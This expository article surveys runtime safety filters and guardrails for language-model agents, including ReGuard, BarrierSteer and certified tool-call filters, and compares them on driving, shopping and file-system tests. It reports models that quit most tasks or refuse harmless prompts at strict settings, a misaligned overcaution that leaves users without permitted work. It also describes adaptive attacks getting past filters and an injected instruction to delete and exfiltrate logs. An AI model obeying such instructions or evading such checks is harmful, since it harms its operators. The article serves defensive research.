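
Their safety margin measures what happens in the world, whatever words the agent uses. For a car, it is the distance to the nearest obstacle or road edge. For a shopping agent, it is the user's budget minus the total price of the cart.

The filter also needs the value function V, which is the margin that the best actions can still achieve. Suppose the budget is 50 dollars, the cart holds items priced at 40, 25, 20, 15, 10 and 5 dollars, and the agent can remove three of them before checkout. Only the total at checkout counts, so the best strategy is to remove the three most expensive items.

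| Cart | Removals left | Margin now (dollars) | Best margin at checkout, V (dollars) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| All six items | 3 | −65 | 20 |
| After removing the 5-dollar item | 2 | −60 | 5 |
| After also removing the 10-dollar item | 1 | −50 | −10 |

Both removals improve the current margin, so a filter that checked only the next step would approve them. After the second removal, the agent can no longer get the cart under budget.

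Most tasks have no such simple formula for V. Pandya and colleagues therefore trained a small language model, Llama-3.2-1B, to estimate it from a text description of the scene or web page. The model tried actions in a simulator, which returned the true margin h after each one. Training moved the estimate for each action towards

(1 − γ)h + γ min(h, best estimate for the next state)

Setting γ = 1 would give the usual backward calculation of V. The team used 0.99 because a value just below 1 lets standard training methods converge. For driving, they extended the rule so that the car also had to reach a goal.

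The resulting guardrail, ReGuard, allows an action if its estimated value is positive and otherwise replaces it with a recovery action. ReGuard works without access to the agent's internals, so one guardrail can protect different agents.

### Driving and shopping tests

In the driving test, a simulated car moved at constant speed past two obstacles. Every half second, it could steer left, right or straight ahead. In the first setup, ReGuard's recovery actions controlled the car for the whole run.

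| What chose the steering | Reached the goal | Failed |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Same kind of training, with the car's exact state | 85.2% | 13.2% |
| ReGuard, from text | 77.3% | 18.8% |
| Small model trained on another AI's safety judgements | 44.4% | 55.6% |
| GPT-5 with minimal reasoning | 39.5% | 59.4% |
| GPT-4o | 31.7% | 68.2% |

Working from text lowered the success rate by about 8 percentage points. Training on another AI's judgements lowered it much more. When that judge was told the correct action, success rose to 81.9%, so the poor result came mainly from the judge's mistakes. GPT-5 and GPT-4o had no training for this task, and their results are weak evidence about newer models.

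ReGuard was less reliable at deciding when to intervene. It rejected only 56% of the actions from which its own recovery policy would fail (its true negative rate). It accepted the other 44% because it overestimated its ability to recover. It wrongly rejected only 1% of the actions after which the best backup controller could have kept the car safe. A switching threshold above zero might catch more of the dangerous actions but cause more interventions.

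The shopping test had a $50 budget and allowed at most five removals. ReGuard succeeded with seven of eight starting carts (87.5%), compared with five for the same model without the safety training. GPT-4o also succeeded with seven. Seven successes out of eight are consistent with a true rate from about 47% to almost 100%, so this test can't show whether ReGuard or GPT-4o is better.

### Stopping and recovering

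Pandya and colleagues then used ReGuard to supervise other driving agents. They compared it with a guardrail that predicted only whether the next action would cause a crash and, if so, stopped the simulation. The stop-only guardrail had the lowest failure rate, but agents reached the goal no more often with it than without it.

A guardrail that only stops an agent can look safer than one that steers it to the goal, because halted runs count as neither failures nor successes. Suppose an agent reaches the goal in 40 of 100 runs and crashes in the other 60. A stop-only guardrail that halts 50 of those 60 runs leaves 10 failures and 40 successes. A guardrail that steers 35 of the 60 to the goal leaves 25 failures and 75 successes.

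A real car can't stop instantly. At 10 metres per second, the speed given in the agents' instructions, it would travel 5 metres between decisions. It would need 10 metres to stop if it braked at 5 metres per second squared, so a warning one step ahead could come too late.

Adding a good recovery policy to the stop-only monitor did not help much either. One such policy reached the goal in 81.9% of runs when it drove from the start, but the monitor often handed control to it too late to avoid a crash. ReGuard learned its monitor and recovery policy together and had the highest success rate with every agent.

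Stopping works better when nothing gets worse while the agent waits. *Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested 12 language models on 144 simulated tasks that had incomplete instructions and involved tools such as bank accounts and door locks. Telling the models to quit whenever they could not rule out harm raised the average safety score by 0.40 on a 0-to-3 scale and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03.

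Claude 4 Sonnet quit 72% of the tasks, and its safety score more than doubled. It lost almost no helpfulness, but it had little to lose, having started at only about 1 out of 3. GPT-4o's helpfulness fell by 0.31. Quitting before sending a payment usually does no harm while the user clarifies the request, but quitting after shutting down an old server and before starting its replacement leaves the service offline.

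A filter can also restrict an agent without ending its task. *SafeMCP* (2026) describes one that predicts the state after each tool call and removes any tools that could then cause irreversible harm, while the agent continues with the remaining tools.

### Intervention rates and weak agents

In Pandya and colleagues' third test, ReGuard gave spoken-style advice to a driver simulated by another language model. One version of the driver followed only advice that sounded urgent.

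| Simulated driver | Failures alone | Failures with ReGuard | Success alone | Success with ReGuard | Steps with intervention |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary | 54.7% | 25.4% | 44.9% | 64.2% | 62.1% |
| Follows only urgent advice | 67.8% | 57.1% | 26.4% | 41.6% | 72.4% |

These results mostly measure persuasion, because ReGuard's prompt contained the correct steering action, calculated with full information about the car. When ReGuard advised the ordinary driver at every step, 84.9% of runs succeeded, compared with 82.4% for the untrained model when it was also given the correct action.

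A last-resort filter has to intervene often when the agent is weak. The driver failed in more than half of its runs without help, and the filter's intervention rate was 62.1%.

Baheri and Wei (2026) show this effect more directly in *Controller-Agnostic Runtime Safety Certificates for Tool-Using AI Agents* by putting one unchanged filter in front of several models. For every 100 tool calls that went ahead, the filter blocked 43 proposed calls from a model with 3 billion parameters and 6.5 from one with 7 billion.

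### Scores that are not distances

A rise in a guardrail score from 0.2 to 0.4 does not measure a loss of safety margin in the way that a robot's move from 2 metres to 1 metre from a wall does. The text being scored may also lack the fact that decides whether a reply is allowed. Xiao constructed 64 pairs of cases with identical text, in which a separate policy allowed the reply in one case and forbade it in the other. A classifier that sees only the text must get one case in each pair wrong, whereas checking the policy gave the right answer in all 128 cases.

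Looking further ahead doesn't solve this problem if the margin still comes from a classifier. Karnik and Bansal (2025), in *Preemptive Detection and Steering of LLM Misalignment via Latent Reachability*, apply reachability to a language model's hidden state, the numbers inside the model as it writes. Their margin is

h = 0.5 − the probability that the text is offensive, according to a classifier

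A second network predicts the lowest margin in the rest of the answer. If the prediction falls to a threshold, the filter tries small changes to the hidden state and applies the one with the highest predicted margin. This can change an answer before the offensive words appear, but even a perfect prediction would reproduce the classifier's mistakes. A negative prediction means that the answer is predicted to fail without intervention, not that failure is unavoidable, as a negative value would mean for a robot.

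Outcome margins do not rely on the classifier, but they require an outcome that can be measured. Pandya and colleagues note that their method needs a simulator with reliable safety signals, which many tasks lack. It is hard to see what a simulator could measure to determine how close a chemistry answer comes to helping someone build a weapon.

### Dynamics of a language model

A proof of forward invariance requires a model of how actions change the state. For a robot, this model comes from physics, but nobody has an equivalent for conversations. *BarrierSteer* (Tran, Verma and colleagues, 2026) uses a local approximation, which assumes that the filter can directly set how the hidden state changes from one token (a word or part of a word) to the next. It then applies the decay rule to learned classifiers, which serve as the margin functions.

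The proof covers one step at a time. It applies to the hidden state, and extends to the text only if the classifiers correctly identify what is harmful. The filter acts when the hidden state is already outside the learned safe set, and there a larger α makes the filter stricter. The table shows results for a small model, Qwen2-1.5B, against attacks designed to get past the defence.

| α | Adapted attacks that succeeded | Harmless prompts refused | General-knowledge score |
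| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| No filter | 62% | 28% | 55.7 |
| 0.001 | 57% | 28% | 55.7 |
| 0.01 | 25% | 29% | 55.7 |
| 0.1 | 13% | 60% | 50.2 |
| 1 | 3% | 77% | 37.8 |

Tran and colleagues set α to 0.01 in their main tests. This setting cuts successful attacks by more than half with little change in the other two columns, while higher settings make the model refuse most of the harmless prompts. But even at the lowest α, the model's score on a mathematics test fell from 25% to 13%. Three other steering methods caused a similar drop, so the cause may be something all four methods share.

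Baheri and Wei estimate the dynamics of the agent's environment instead of the language model's:

1. Engineers describe the state with a few yes-or-no facts, such as whether the agent has permission to write files and whether the user has confirmed the change.
2. They use logs to estimate how often each action leads from one state to another.
3. They add an allowance for sampling error to each estimate.
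4. They work backwards from the harmful states, assuming the worst permitted action and the worst probabilities within the allowance.

The calculation gives an upper bound on the risk for the whole task. The filter forbids actions until this bound falls below the chosen limit. Because the calculation assumes the worst possible agent, operators can replace the language model without recalculating the bound.

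The allowance depends on the number of observations, n:

β = √((2/n) ln((2^k − 2)R/δ))

Here k is the number of possible next states, R is the number of uncertain state-action pairs, and δ is the chance that at least one estimate lies outside its allowance. The true probability of any one outcome can exceed its estimate by at most β/2. With k = 2, R = 100 and δ = 0.05, an action that never caused harm in 4,000 observations could still have up to a 3.2% chance of causing it. Lowering that upper bound to 0.5% takes about 166,000 observations. If the logs contain too few observations of an action, the calculation uses the worst outcome that the engineers listed as possible.

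Baheri and Wei tested the filter in a simulated file system, using logs from a careful scripted agent that had never caused harm. A simpler filter, which treated unseen events as impossible, certified zero risk, but an adversarial agent still caused harm every time. The new filter prevented this harm while forbidding only 4.2% of state-action pairs. They then ran it with seven agents, six of them based on small language models. The worst agent caused harm in 84.7% of episodes without the filter, and no agent caused harm in 1,050 episodes with it.

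Blocking an action and letting the model choose again also helped it complete tasks. The 3-billion-parameter model's success rate rose from 3.3% to 38.7% because, after a block, it went back and obtained the confirmation it had skipped. It could not have done this if the first block had ended the task.

The guarantee requires that the chosen facts capture everything in the agent's history that affects what happens next. It also requires a complete list of possible outcomes and a stop action that is always safe. The logs can show that a fact is missing, but they can't prove that none are. When Baheri and Wei removed the fact about confirmation, their test detected a problem in four of the seven state-action pairs with enough data. The approach suits a file system much better than a conversation about toxicology, where a few yes-or-no facts are unlikely to determine whether an answer will cause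 harm.

### Small risks over long tasks

Small risks at each step add up over an agent's task or a long conversation, as they do over a robot's run. For conversations, *Certified Multi-Turn Robustness for LLM Safety via Compositional Bounds and Safety Persistence* (2026) proposes a tighter bound than the product of the bounds for each turn. It separates the risk of staying within one type of conversation from the risk of moving to another.

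Pan, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-risk-aware Agent Safety*, replace separate thresholds with a risk budget for the whole task. A step may go ahead only if

estimated risk of the step ≤ total budget − cost of the steps so far

A filter with a threshold of 3 per step would allow ten steps with an estimated risk of 2 each, but a shared risk budget of 10 would run out after five. The risk estimate gives more weight to the worst outcomes among several samples. If a step's risk exceeds the remaining budget, the system undoes the step and tries another action.

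With Llama3-70B as the agent, this reduced the success rate of attacks hidden in outside data from 45.5% to 14.0%, and performance without attacks did not fall. Direct attacks still succeeded 43.5% of the time, down from 87.8%. The costs come from fixed rules and a language model's risk scores, so the budget is not a probability of harm.

Agents can also forecast the consequences of each action. Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2026) tested this with four recent models in *Predictive Safety Guardrails Do Not Always Make LLM Agents Safer* and found mixed results. When a forecast could block an action, compliance with safety rules in digital office tasks rose by 3 to 10 points out of 100, but task completion fell for three of the models, and the agents used 6.3 times as many tokens on average. In simulated household tasks, only one of the four models completed a larger share of runs safely.

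When the team then replaced the forecasts with irrelevant text for one model, Qwen3.5-27B, compliance rose by another 3.5 points but task completion fell by 10.5. With inverted forecasts, compliance reached 90.1 and completion fell to 13.7. Some of the apparent safety gain must therefore come from interrupting the agent, which doesn't require correct forecasts.

Trying each action in a separate copy of the environment gave reliable evidence about its immediate effect, but compliance (84.7) was no better than with ordinary forecasts (85.1). An action can be safe in itself and still lead to a violation later. Forecasts were also less reliable beyond the first step, where several models missed many more of the risky actions. Their overall accuracy stayed fairly stable because most actions were harmless.

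### Inputs that adapt to the filter

People who want a blocked answer can rephrase their request until it passes the filter, whereas wind does not change in response to a robot's filter. Computing V for the worst disturbance requires a limit on the disturbance, and nobody knows an equivalent limit for text. Conformal calibration doesn't help either, because the rephrased requests may no longer resemble the calibration data.

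Tran and colleagues trained their filter on nine known types of attack. To measure how much adaptation matters, they then tested it on new harmful requests, using the same attack types and an adaptive attack.

| Model | Known attacks: no filter | Known attacks: filter | Adaptive attack: no filter | Adaptive attack: filter |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Gemma-2-9B | 19.5% | 0.0% | 70% | 53% |
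| Ministral-8B | 51.2% | 0.8% | 74% | 20% |
| Llama2-7B | 6.1% | 1.3% | 72% | 2% |
| Qwen2-1.5B | 23.9% | 0.7% | 62% | 25% |

A developer who tested only the known attacks would expect fewer than 2% to succeed with any of these models. The adaptive attack succeeded far more often with three of them, although the Gemma result varied widely between training runs.

A filter can also guard a different model from the one in its training data. *TRACE* (2026) describes a barrier filter for conversations, trained on four types of attack against GPT-3.5-turbo and evaluated with Llama-3.1-8B at a threshold of 0.

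A filter that checks actions against recorded facts is less affected by changes in wording. In Baheri and Wei's file-system test, hidden instructions told the agent to delete the production logs and send them out. Without the filter, the attack succeeded in 31 of 39 attempts against the 7-billion-parameter model. The filter blocked the delete commands without trying to recognise the malicious text, and the model completed as many tasks as before.
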